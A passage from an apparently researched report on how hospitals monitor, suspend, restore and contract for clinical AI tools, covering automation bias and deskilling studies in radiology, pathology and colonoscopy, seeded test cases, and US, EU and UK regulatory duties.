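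*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, lists changes to imaging protocols and image-acquisition software among the possible causes of a problem. Detailed logs speed up the search for the cause. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* describes using logs to separate model errors from misconfigured data and brief connection failures.

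In the invented hospital, 39 of the 72 flags came from one portable machine, which takes a fifth of the X-rays and normally accounts for about 8 flags. An engineer had updated its software that Monday. The other machines' flag rates were normal.

Real findings can have several causes at once. *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford tool that identifies surgical patients who would benefit from joint care by a hospital physician. The tool's specificity was at least 95% in tests on past cases but 74% in live use, where its sensitivity was 94%.

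The researchers examined physicians' comments on 203 apparent false alarms. In 76 cases, the physician thought the patient's condition was not complex enough for joint care. In 52, the patient was going to intensive care or belonged to a surgical service outside the scheme, and nobody had given the tool the rules for these exclusions. Another 21 involved records that were incomplete or that changed on the day of surgery.

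The researchers also reviewed all 19 patients whom the tool appeared to have missed. The language model had misapplied its criteria in only 2 cases. In 7 the criteria were too narrow, and in 6 the physician had made a mistake, such as selecting the wrong answer on the feedback form. A better language model would have prevented few of these errors, and Wang and colleagues propose changing the criteria and adding checks instead.

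The fall in specificity is partly doubtful because the reference standard changed. In the earlier tests, reviewers judged suitability from each patient's chart and found that physicians in routine work identified only 55% of suitable patients. The live specificity was measured against physicians' routine decisions instead. If 100 of 200 patients are suitable and physicians choose 55 of those 100, a perfect tool would flag all 100, but 45 would count as false alarms, giving a specificity of 69%. Physicians could see the tool's advice during the live period, so they probably missed fewer patients than before. Even so, when reviewers checked 15 rejected patients who never received joint care, 6 clearly met the criteria.

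### Choosing a response

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends matching the response to the level of risk. The cause matters just as much, since retraining a model will not repair a broken data feed. Once the hospital has ruled out a simple repair, it has eight main options.

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining staff | The tool works as before, but clinicians ignore it, trust it too much or use it on the wrong patients | Habits usually change only a little |
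| Restricting the patient group | Errors cluster in patients whom staff can identify beforehand, such as those with deformed hips | Those patients lose any benefit |
| Moving the alert threshold | The tool still ranks patients well but gives too many false alarms or misses too many cases | Fewer false alarms usually mean more misses, and the reverse |
| Recalibration | The tool ranks patients well but overstates or understates their risk | It can hide a performative effect |
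| Full retraining | The meaning of the findings has changed, or the tool ranks patients badly | It needs new labels and a new evaluation |
| Rollback to the previous version | The fault began with an update, and the old version still works safely | Faults that the update fixed will return |
| Suspension | Serious harm is possible and staff cannot quickly confine it | Patients lose the tool's benefit, and staff need a fallback |
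| Retirement | The tool brings no benefit, nobody can fix it at a reasonable cost, or support has ended | The hospital needs a permanent replacement for the work |

A hospital can usually act alone to retrain staff, restrict a tool's use or suspend the tool, but it often needs the manufacturer's help to retrain the model or restore an old version.

Recalibration changes the stated risks without changing the order of patients. Suppose 10% of the patients to whom a tool assigns a 20% risk actually deteriorate. Their odds should be 0.11 instead of 0.25, so a simple correction multiplies every patient's odds by 0.44. A stated risk of 50% becomes 31%. The AUC stays the same, so recalibration cannot fix poor ranking.

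But it can change who gets an alert. If the hospital keeps its threshold at 30%, only patients who would previously have scored about 49% or more will now trigger one. As with retraining, this is dangerous if staff lowered the observed risk by treating flagged patients early. The hospital should rule that out first, and review the threshold at the same time.

Suspending a faulty tool can do more harm than the fault. The deterioration alert in the earlier example prevented 40 events per 1,000 patients. At a hospital with 1,000 such patients a month, each week without the alert would lead to about nine more events. The pneumothorax tool could add at most four diagnoses per 10,000 X-rays, so suspending it for a week would do much less harm.

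For the portable machine, the best first response is for radiologists to ignore the tool's results on that machine's X-rays and keep using it on the rest. Raising the threshold for every machine would reduce the false alarms but could cause misses on machines that were working normally.

### Testing the response and closing the finding

The radiology lead then tests a higher threshold for the portable machine on X-rays taken since the update. After two weeks she has 280 X-rays, enough to see whether the flag rate is roughly back to normal. But only about three of those patients will have a pneumothorax, so she can't tell whether the tool still detects it. Collecting 85 pneumothorax cases from that machine would take more than a year. She could ask the manufacturer to pool cases from other hospitals with the same machine and software. Until she has enough evidence, radiologists should read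 X-rays from that machine as if the tool had not analyzed them.

Users need to know which machine has the problem, when it began, what to do instead and when the restriction ends. The hospital should also review patients who had X-rays between the update and the warning. If the fault causes false alarms, staff check whether anyone received unnecessary treatment. If it causes misses, a radiologist rereads the unflagged X-rays.

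After the new threshold takes effect, the machine needs its own baseline and control chart. The radiology lead might check the flag rate weekly for the first two months and include the machine's confirmed cases in the next full audit. She should close the finding only when a repeat audit shows that the response worked, even if the manufacturer says it has fixed the problem.

### Authority to override, suspend and restore

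Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the patient safety organisation ECRI, said in November 2026 that before introducing an AI tool, health systems should decide who has the authority to act. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates three decisions: overriding the tool immediately, suspending its use across a unit, and deciding that it is safe to use again.

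The clinician treating the patient should be able to override the tool immediately, without asking permission. Suspending the tool affects many patients, but a dangerous fault may appear at night, so someone on duty at all hours needs the power to suspend it. A senior radiologist or the site manager could do this and tell the tool's owners afterwards. Unnecessary suspensions have drawbacks, so the rule should describe which kinds of fault justify suspending the tool.

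Restoring the tool is less urgent than pausing it and needs more evidence. The people who introduced the tool should not make this decision alone. Joyce and colleagues recommend a governance team that oversees the team running the tool and, if possible, shares no members with it. The Digital Medicine Society proposes a named steward for each model and a board that includes clinical information, data, IT and safety leaders. Its escalation plan is to pause the tool, then recalibrate it, then retire it. Pausing the whole tool is excessive for a fault in one X-ray machine, because restricting the tool's use can contain the problem.

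Utah's dispute over suspending the Doctronic pilot showed that people can disagree about who has the final say. A hospital can avoid some of these disputes by deciding in advance whose view prevails if the clinical lead and the tool's technical owner disagree.

People named as responsible for a tool also leave. One interviewee in the responsibility study described training junior engineers who then left for better-paid jobs. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to reassign responsibility whenever someone changes role, and to keep a searchable inventory of who is accountable for each tool.

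Health Data Management suggests drills and incident reviews to test whether the protocol works. In a drill, a manager could announce during a night shift that the deterioration alert is unavailable. Observers would see whether staff know whom to call, whether that person can switch the tool off, and whether nurses return to the older method of checking patients.

### Changes that the regulator has approved in advance

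A tool may also change because its manufacturer planned the change years earlier. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a US manufacturer can get such changes authorised along with the original device. FDA issued the current edition in August 2025. The guidance is not legally binding, and it recommends that a plan contain three parts:

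1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol explains how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate performance and release the update.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in a legal summary of the guidance, note that it also explains when a change still needs a new submission. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan does not give blanket permission for a tool to learn by itself, serve a new purpose or have its model replaced without limits. For example, the maker of a pneumothorax tool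 could use a plan to retrain it on images from new X-ray machines, but not to add lung cancer detection.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, was updated under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data had not been used to train it. The protocol also required a comparison with the old version in subgroups of patients, to confirm that the new one was not unacceptably worse. This comparison matters because an update could meet the original targets and still perform worse than the old version.

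Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found authorised plans for only 43 of 794 AI devices that FDA cleared or approved between 2023 and 2025. Of those plans, 74% described how the manufacturer would notify users. Of these, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% on a notice in the software and 30% on writing to users directly. Some used more than one method.

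A hospital could easily overlook a change to the instructions. Its alert threshold, control charts and staff training may all depend on the old version, and FDA's authorisation does not show how the new version performs on that hospital's patients. An update that improves average accuracy can still make the tool perform worse at one site. Tools without a plan can change too, since not every software change requires a new submission. In either case, the hospital needs enough notice to test the change, and the contract is the best place to require that notice.

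### What the contract should cover

Joyce and colleagues say hospitals should require manufacturers to highlight version changes that could affect safety. Vague promises to "communicate updates" are hard to enforce, so the contract should include specific terms:

- advance notice of each update, with a description of what changed and the manufacturer's test results
- time to run the old and new versions on the same cases, and the right to delay the update or return to the old version if it remains safe
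- logs of inputs, outputs, times and software versions, which the hospital can export and keep for longer than the interval between audits
- the right to submit test cases, audit the tool and share results with other hospitals and regulators
- named contacts and deadlines for investigating faults, with immediate notice of serious faults found elsewhere
- a way to switch the tool off without disabling the rest of the patient record

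*Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026), whose recommendations were developed with lawyers, advises hospitals to require contractual error measures that correspond to concrete harms, and to revise them during the trial period. A translation tool that gets 2% of sentences wrong may be tolerable if the errors are in greetings, but not if they are in drug doses. The paper also recommends obtaining the manufacturer's own risk assessment.

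*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends using procurement to divide monitoring duties explicitly between the manufacturer and the hospital. Otherwise each may assume the other is doing the monitoring. Small hospitals may lack the bargaining power or legal staff to get good terms. The Digital Medicine Society describes long negotiations in which both sides try to define validation, monitoring and reporting duties from scratch. It wants standard terms and is running a project to develop practical tools for hospitals and manufacturers.

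Contracts should also cover when and how to retire the tool. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) calls for a plan to remove a tool safely if it keeps failing or the manufacturer goes out of business. For tools that keep learning and that nobody can monitor properly, it suggests a "sunset" clause, under which the licence expires after a short period unless the tool passes a new evaluation.

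The fallback procedure has to account for staffing. Based on the workload in MASAI, a breast screening service that had moved to AI triage would need almost 80% more readings by radiologists from the day it suspended the tool. If it had already reduced its radiologists' hours, a contractual right to suspend the tool would be of little practical use. The service could keep some reserve capacity, arrange help from another hospital or decide in advance which women can safely wait.

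### Do hospitals act on what they find?

There is little evidence on who acts on audit findings, and most of it is discouraging. The responsibility study found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plans, even at large academic centres. A chief medical informatics officer said that five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first rule was simply to check each tool at least once a year. Another interviewee's team set thresholds for drift and tried retraining models that crossed them. The study drew on only 21 people's accounts of their own experience, and most of them were in the United States. But in March 2026 Joyce and colleagues reported that there were still no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI tools.

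The interview researchers argue that some institutions benefit from not looking for harms, since they may escape liability for those they did not know about. A written threshold makes it harder to claim ignorance because it records when someone should have acted, so some hospitals may be reluctant to set one. The study cannot show how common such motives are, and lack of time and money could produce much the same behaviour.

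The workload is growing quickly. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* reports that Inova Health in Virginia uses about 70 AI features and adds at least 12 a month. At that rate, it would have more than 200 within a year. Inova tracked them in spreadsheets and Word documents before helping the company Signal 1 develop a monitoring platform. Adding tools to the platform took roughly six to eight weeks. Choosing measures separately for each tool had been slow, so the two organizations created standard sets that, according to Inova's data chief, cover about 95% of what a tool usually needs.

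Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 uses of AI and a dedicated team that tests the riskier ones. It is trying the same platform to see whether it can maintain the quality of those checks with less staff time. Both accounts come from customers of the company, and neither includes a cost per tool or an example of a fault that the platform helped to fix.

Expert time is likely to remain a major cost even if software does the routine monitoring. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* reports that scoring rubrics written by clinicians cost a thousand times as much as those generated by a language model. In the earlier pneumothorax audit, an expert had to review 507 disagreements, which would take about 17 hours at two minutes each. Four such audits a year for each of 70 tools would take about 4,700 hours, roughly what three doctors work in a year,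 excluding the time needed to investigate the findings.

Hospitals don't need to audit every tool that thoroughly. Joyce and colleagues suggest that user feedback and occasional reviews may be enough for low-risk tools, which leaves more expert time for tools that could seriously harm patients. Before signing a contract for a high-risk tool, a hospital should work out whether it can afford to monitor the tool and to run the service without it for a week.

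## Testing whether expert review works

Many of the safeguards described so far depend on a clinician noticing when a tool is wrong. Utah's officials, for example, refused to suspend the Doctronic pilot because a physician was reviewing every renewal. It is unclear from this how many dangerous renewals the physician would have caught. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, warns that human review relies on reviewers being effective and consistent, which they aren't always. Hospitals can measure how well their reviewers do, but counting correct final decisions is not enough.

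### Correction rates

A reviewer's correction rate is the share of the tool's errors that the reviewer puts right. Reviewers also sometimes reject a correct output, so a hospital needs a spoiling rate as well. If the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases:

- Correction rate, *c* = tool errors where the final decision is right / all tool errors
- Spoiling rate, *s* = correct outputs where the final decision is wrong / all correct outputs
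- Accuracy after review = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × (1 − *s*)

Suppose two teams each review 1,000 cases, and the tool is wrong in 100 of them.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool errors corrected (of 100) | 60 | 20 |
| Correct outputs spoiled (of 900) | 45 | 5 |
| Right final decisions (of 1,000) | 915 | 915 |
| Correction rate | 60% | 20% |
| Spoiling rate | 5% | 0.6% |

Both teams are right in 91.5% of cases, slightly more often than the tool alone. But Team B accepts almost everything the tool produces. If a software update doubled the tool's errors from 100 to 200 and neither team changed how it reviewed cases, Team A would get 880 cases right and Team B only 836.

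A hospital should calculate separate correction rates for missed cases and false alarms. In the earlier pneumothorax example, the tool made 505 errors on 10,000 X-rays: 495 false alarms and 10 missed cases. Radiologists who could see the tool's flags rejected 475 of the false alarms but found only 4 of the missed cases, when they would have found 8 without the tool. Their correction rate was 95% overall but 40% for missed cases.

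Blinded adjudication of everyday cases gives a rough correction rate, as long as the experts also check cases where the tool and the clinician agreed. In the earlier adjudication example, clinicians corrected 30 tool errors and let about 10 through, a correction rate of 75%. If the experts had checked only the disagreements, the rate would have appeared to be 100%. Because the estimate of 10 was so rough, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 97%. To get a better estimate, researchers usually create the errors themselves.

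### Automation bias in reading studies

Radiologists showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, long before the current tools. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment with older computer-aided detection software, in which wrong prompts led readers to miss cancers they had identified on their own. It also cites a population-scale study that found an AUC of 0.871 with such software and 0.919 without it.

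*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more recent experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
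|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the correction rate. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the formula gives an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced readers and 71% for the very experienced ones. Accepting every suggestion would have given 70%, so even the very experienced readers improved on the tool by only about one percentage point. However, the product was fictional, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong so often. The experiment cannot show how radiologists respond to rarer errors.

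People also defer to bad advice from other people. Gaube and colleagues, whose experiment is also cited in *Source-Dependent Deference*, gave participants human-written advice and labelled some of it as AI output. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whichever label it carried. Doctors may still feel extra pressure to agree with a machine. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that a doctor who overrules an AI tool and turns out to be wrong has to defend that choice, so agreeing may feel safer.

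Two pathology studies report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because of how they calculate those rates. In a randomised crossover trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the tool was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Twelve readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer, which is 0.2% of all readings but 10% of those where the tool was wrong. The low overall rate therefore reflects the tool's accuracy more than the pathologists' vigilance.

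In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw AI advice and could revise their estimates. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% cut-off to agree with the advice. These changes introduced slightly more errors (38) than they corrected (29). The researchers report an automation bias rate of 7%, but this too is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right.

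Explanations of the tool's reasoning do not reliably help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more when an output is hard to check. Long summaries of patients' records are hard to check, so clinicians may defer to them too much.

### Wrong advice from language models

Researchers in Pakistan tested physicians with deliberately wrong language-model advice between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and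 inserted errors into three of the six for the rest.

Physicians given advice with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians who received the flawed advice put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with good advice, they did so in only about 62% of the cases with bad advice.

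Only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so the correction rate among physicians who read the bad advice may have been even lower. The trial shows that 20 hours of AI training is not enough protection, but not whether the training helped, because all participants received it.

Warnings may do more. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. Three other language models supplied the ratings. The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

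The result is encouraging for a cheap measure, but the score averages good and bad advice, so it doesn't show how often physicians corrected errors and how often they rejected good advice. The traffic light also helps only if the other models detect ChatGPT's mistakes, and a green light on a wrong answer could be worse than no light.

All these physicians worked on written cases that researchers had designed. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, doctors who had the chatbot's help wrote notes that were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who worked without it. The trial's researchers take this as evidence that doctors were not copying the AI's text. This is somewhat reassuring about everyday use, but it doesn't show how often doctors corrected the chatbot's errors, because nobody isolated the cases where it was wrong.

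### Deskilling in colonoscopy

Automation bias affects decisions clinicians make while using a tool, whereas deskilling is a loss of unaided ability after a period of using one. The best-known evidence for deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Endoscopists search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some use software that marks possible growths on the screen. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers.

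*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021. From then on, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether the tool was used. The study included only colonoscopies done without the tool, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

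Unaided adenoma detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. But the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed. Advanced adenomas are the ones most likely to become cancer.

The centres were also much busier in the second period, when they did 1,382 colonoscopies, with and without the tool. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Fatigue, hurry or a different mix of patients could therefore explain some of the fall. Budzyń and colleagues also had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while removing the scope. The biggest falls came at the two centres with the highest starting rates,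 so some of the change may have been regression to the mean. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that Budzyń and colleagues don't make clear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to go without the tool.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. He suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The colonoscopies done with the tool do not fit that explanation well, because their detection rate was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%. If endoscopists had only relaxed when the tool was off, detection with the tool should have been higher than before. A change in patients or workload, or a real loss of skill, would lower both rates.

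Other studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of a detection tool. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Japanese hospital that had a tool in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years.

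| Study | Measure | Before the tool | Later, without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Patients with an adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced endoscopists | Patients with a polyp of 5 mm or more found | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced endoscopists | As above | 31.9% | 36.3% |
| Okumura and colleagues | Trend in adenoma detection over three years | Not comparable | No decline |

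The Norwegian study has a better design than the Polish one for this purpose, because it was planned in advance and each endoscopist went through all three phases. It still cannot rule out some deskilling. For experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the inexperienced endoscopists did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, and improvement from ordinary practice over two years could have hidden a small loss. The measure also ignores polyps under 5 mm, so endoscopists could have become worse at finding these without affecting the Norwegian figures. That kind of loss would also fit the steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland.

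In the Japanese study, endoscopists with high detection rates got better even without the tool, and those with low rates stayed much the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered one hospital and that the team included developers of the tool.

A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), interprets the same data differently. Endoscopists found more large adenomas in the rooms without the tool, and they found invasive cancers there at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the tool distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. However, the hospital did not randomly assign patients to rooms, and an invasive cancer is usually hard to overlook, so the rooms without the tool may have had sicker patients. Overall, the evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy is weak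 and inconsistent, but nobody has shown that deskilling doesn't happen.

### Seeded test cases

A hospital can measure its own correction rate with seeded cases, which are past cases with a settled answer and an output chosen by the auditors. The experiments described above use the same method. The Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) recommends similar exercises for training, in which staff practise overriding wrong outputs away from patients.

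A pneumothorax test might work as follows:

1. Auditors choose 40 old X-rays whose diagnosis later scans have confirmed.
2. They attach a wrong output to 10, half of them misses and half false alarms, and a correct output to the other 30.
3. Each radiologist reads all 40 in the usual software.
4. The auditors calculate correction and spoiling rates, then show each radiologist the cases they got wrong.

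Reviewing 40 X-rays at two minutes each takes a radiologist 80 minutes, or about 13 hours in total for a department of ten. If the department corrects 60 of the 100 wrong outputs it reviews, its true correction rate is probably between 50% and 70%. A single radiologist who corrects 6 out of 10 could have a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, so one round is too imprecise to rank individuals.

Radiologists who know they are taking a test will probably read more carefully than usual. Hiding seeded cases among real ones avoids this but is riskier, because a false result could reach a real patient's record or delay an urgent scan. The software would have to intercept the report as soon as the radiologist signed it, and staff should know in advance that such cases exist. A separate test session is a better start for most hospitals. The experiments show that seeded cases can reveal automation bias,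 but none tested whether regular seeding improves care.

### A first opinion before the AI output

Seeded cases show whether a clinician's final answer is right. Recording the clinician's opinion before the tool's output appears also makes it possible to see whether the output changed that answer. If a radiologist first writes "no pneumothorax", then changes her report after seeing a false alarm, the tool misled her. If she had already written "pneumothorax" before seeing the alarm, she made the mistake herself. Without the first opinion, both errors would look like automation bias.

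Recording an opinion doesn't stop people from abandoning it, as the 38 spoiled answers in *Stuck on Suggestions* show. It also doesn't help when the tool and the clinician make the same mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a pathology experiment in which AI advice that matched a pathologist's wrong estimate reinforced the error, an effect called false confirmation. A clinician who has committed to an answer and then sees the tool agree may have no reason to look again. A hospital that asks for first opinions should still have experts check a sample of the cases on which everyone agreed. The main drawback of first opinions is the time clinicians spend recording them.

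### Work without the tool

If clinicians regularly work without the tool, the hospital can see whether their unaided ability is changing. This practice may also help preserve that ability, but that has not been proven. The Japanese endoscopists worked this way for three years, and their unaided detection did not decline. The Polish endoscopists also alternated between days with and without the tool, but their unaided detection fell.

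An endoscopy unit that does 1,000 colonoscopies a month and switches the tool off for one in ten does 100 unaided colonoscopies a month. By the same formula as for audits, it needs about 420 to identify a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22%, which would take just over four months. A single endoscopist who did ten unaided colonoscopies a month would need three and a half years.

This policy harms some patients. In the Polish study, detection was about 3 percentage points higher with the tool than without it in the same months. A review of 44 randomised trials, which Zhou cites, found a gap of 8 points. At those rates, the unit would miss adenomas in roughly 3 to 8 patients a month that it would have found with the tool. Many of the extra growths that such tools find are tiny, so the harm is probably less than it appears from these numbers. The same policy would be much harder to justify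 for a tool that detects strokes.

Clinicians also need to know when the tool is not giving predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment with 259 clinicians who made treatment decisions about acute respiratory failure. The software withheld wrong predictions from some of them. This reduced the harm from bad advice overall, but clinicians became more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated. This increase appeared only in clinicians who were new to AI, who may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

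### Relying on a tool outside its scope

Staff can make the same mistake with patients a tool was never meant to assess. In the Royal College of Radiologists' hypothetical case of the child's head scan, the radiographer saw the bleed but relied on the triage tool to alert the radiologist. The tool was not approved for children.

A reading test would not have revealed this problem, because the radiographer recognised the bleed. The next step failed because the hospital had no rule that a radiographer who saw something urgent should tell the radiologist directly, and because adults' and children's scans were on the same reporting list, so the missing flag did not stand out. A hospital could test for this by running a drill in which a simulated scan of a child arrives without a flag, and seeing whether anyone calls the radiologist.

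The case is invented, but it reflects a real risk. The RCR cites a 2022 warning by the American College of Radiology about a tool that failed to detect bleeding in a child's brain. It also cites a review that could not establish whether 41% of AI devices were suitable for children. In the case, the hospital's remedy is to give every child's head scan priority. This works better than a reminder because it protects children even if staff forget which patients the tool covers.

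### Workload limits and feedback

Reviewers may get worse as the day goes on. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* examined 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal. With the computer-aided tool, endoscopists found adenomas in 49.9% of patients in their first three procedures of the day, but in only 39.9% after that. Without the tool, the rate stayed at about 40% all day, so the tool's benefit disappeared after three procedures. The researchers suspect that endoscopists had tired of its alerts.

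A limit on consecutive procedures might preserve the benefit, but the study didn't test one, and fewer procedures per session would lengthen waiting lists. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make pathologists give in to wrong advice more often, but their estimates were less accurate when they did. In the experiment on false confirmation, time pressure weakened the effect. Before setting a limit, a hospital could spread seeded cases across the day and see when its own correction rate drops.

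Each reader should also learn which tool errors they corrected and which they accepted. None of these studies tested such feedback, so the case for it comes mainly from the Cochrane trials of feedback on other kinds of practice. Stanford's endoscopy unit already reports detection rates and withdrawal times to each endoscopist and helps those with low rates improve, according to Zhou. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* suggests that endoscopists with low detection rates in particular may need structured feedback, since the tool alone did not improve their unaided work. Feedback takes little extra work once a hospital has run a seeded test, but for everyday cases experts must first decide whether the reader or the tool was right.

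### Skills that can lapse

All this effort assumes that clinicians' unaided skill is worth keeping. Tucker defends that assumption by arguing that a biased tool without supervision could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale, and sums up the opposing view as "who cares if more cancer is identified". According to Medical Economics, an essay in JAMA in August 2026 went further than the opposing view and suggested that physicians who oversee AI-assisted care might make it worse for patients.

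The arithmetic of correction rates supports this for very accurate tools. Suppose the tool in the two-team example improves until it is wrong in only 10 of 1,000 cases, and neither team changes its habits. Team A corrects 6 errors but spoils about 50 correct outputs, so it gets 947 cases right, compared with 990 for the tool alone. Team B gets 987, so the more independent-minded reviewers now do more damage. This comparison counts every mistake equally. Review could still be worthwhile if the 6 corrected errors would have been fatal and the 50 spoiled outputs led only to an extra scan.

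A hospital can reasonably let clinicians lose a skill if the tool alone does better than clinicians on the hospital's own patients, and if later test results or outcomes will reveal the tool's errors without anyone needing the skill. The hospital also needs a fallback for when the tool fails, and the skill must not be one that clinicians use in other parts of their work.

Colonoscopy does not meet these conditions. The tool can mark only what the endoscopist shows it with the camera, so a careless inspection makes the tool miss things too. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that such tools reduce bowel cancer or deaths from it. Reading low-risk mammograms comes closer to meeting the conditions, because a service can count the cancers that appear later, though this may take years.

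Trainees are a separate problem because they have not yet developed the skill themselves. An editorial reported by the limbic warns that a detection tool could hide trainees' weaknesses until they have to work without it. The Norwegian results give this some support. Inexperienced endoscopists found polyps in 39.5% of patients with the tool, up from 31.9%. After they stopped using it, their adjusted rate was no better than before they started. Training programmes should assess trainees without the tool before letting them rely on it.

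Even when a hospital can let most staff lose a skill, it needs a few experts who keep it to judge the cases in the next audit. Those experts need to do enough work without the AI tool to stay in practice, and the hospital should test them with seeded cases too.

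## How medical regulators and accreditors organise oversight

Most of the checks described so far are optional for hospitals. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, the law mainly requires manufacturers to collect safety information and report serious incidents. None of the three has a general rule requiring hospitals to measure an AI tool's accuracy at fixed intervals.

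The table lists the main duties that apply once a tool is in use. The EU and the UK put medical devices into class I, IIa, IIb or III, with the riskiest devices in class III.

| Rule | Who acts | Duty | Interval or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device reporting rules | Manufacturer | Report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
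| US device reporting rules | Hospital | Report deaths to FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer | 10 working days, plus a yearly summary |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | Write a periodic safety report | Every year for classes IIb and III, at least every two years for class IIa |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | Report serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a serious public health threat |
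| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Manufacturer | Collect and analyse data on performance | Throughout the tool's life, under the manufacturer's own plan |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Hospital | Assign trained people to oversee the tool, monitor it, report risks and keep logs | Throughout use, with logs kept for at least six months |
| Post-market surveillance regulations, Great Britain | Manufacturer | Write a safety report | Every year for classes IIb and III, every two years for IIa, every three for I |
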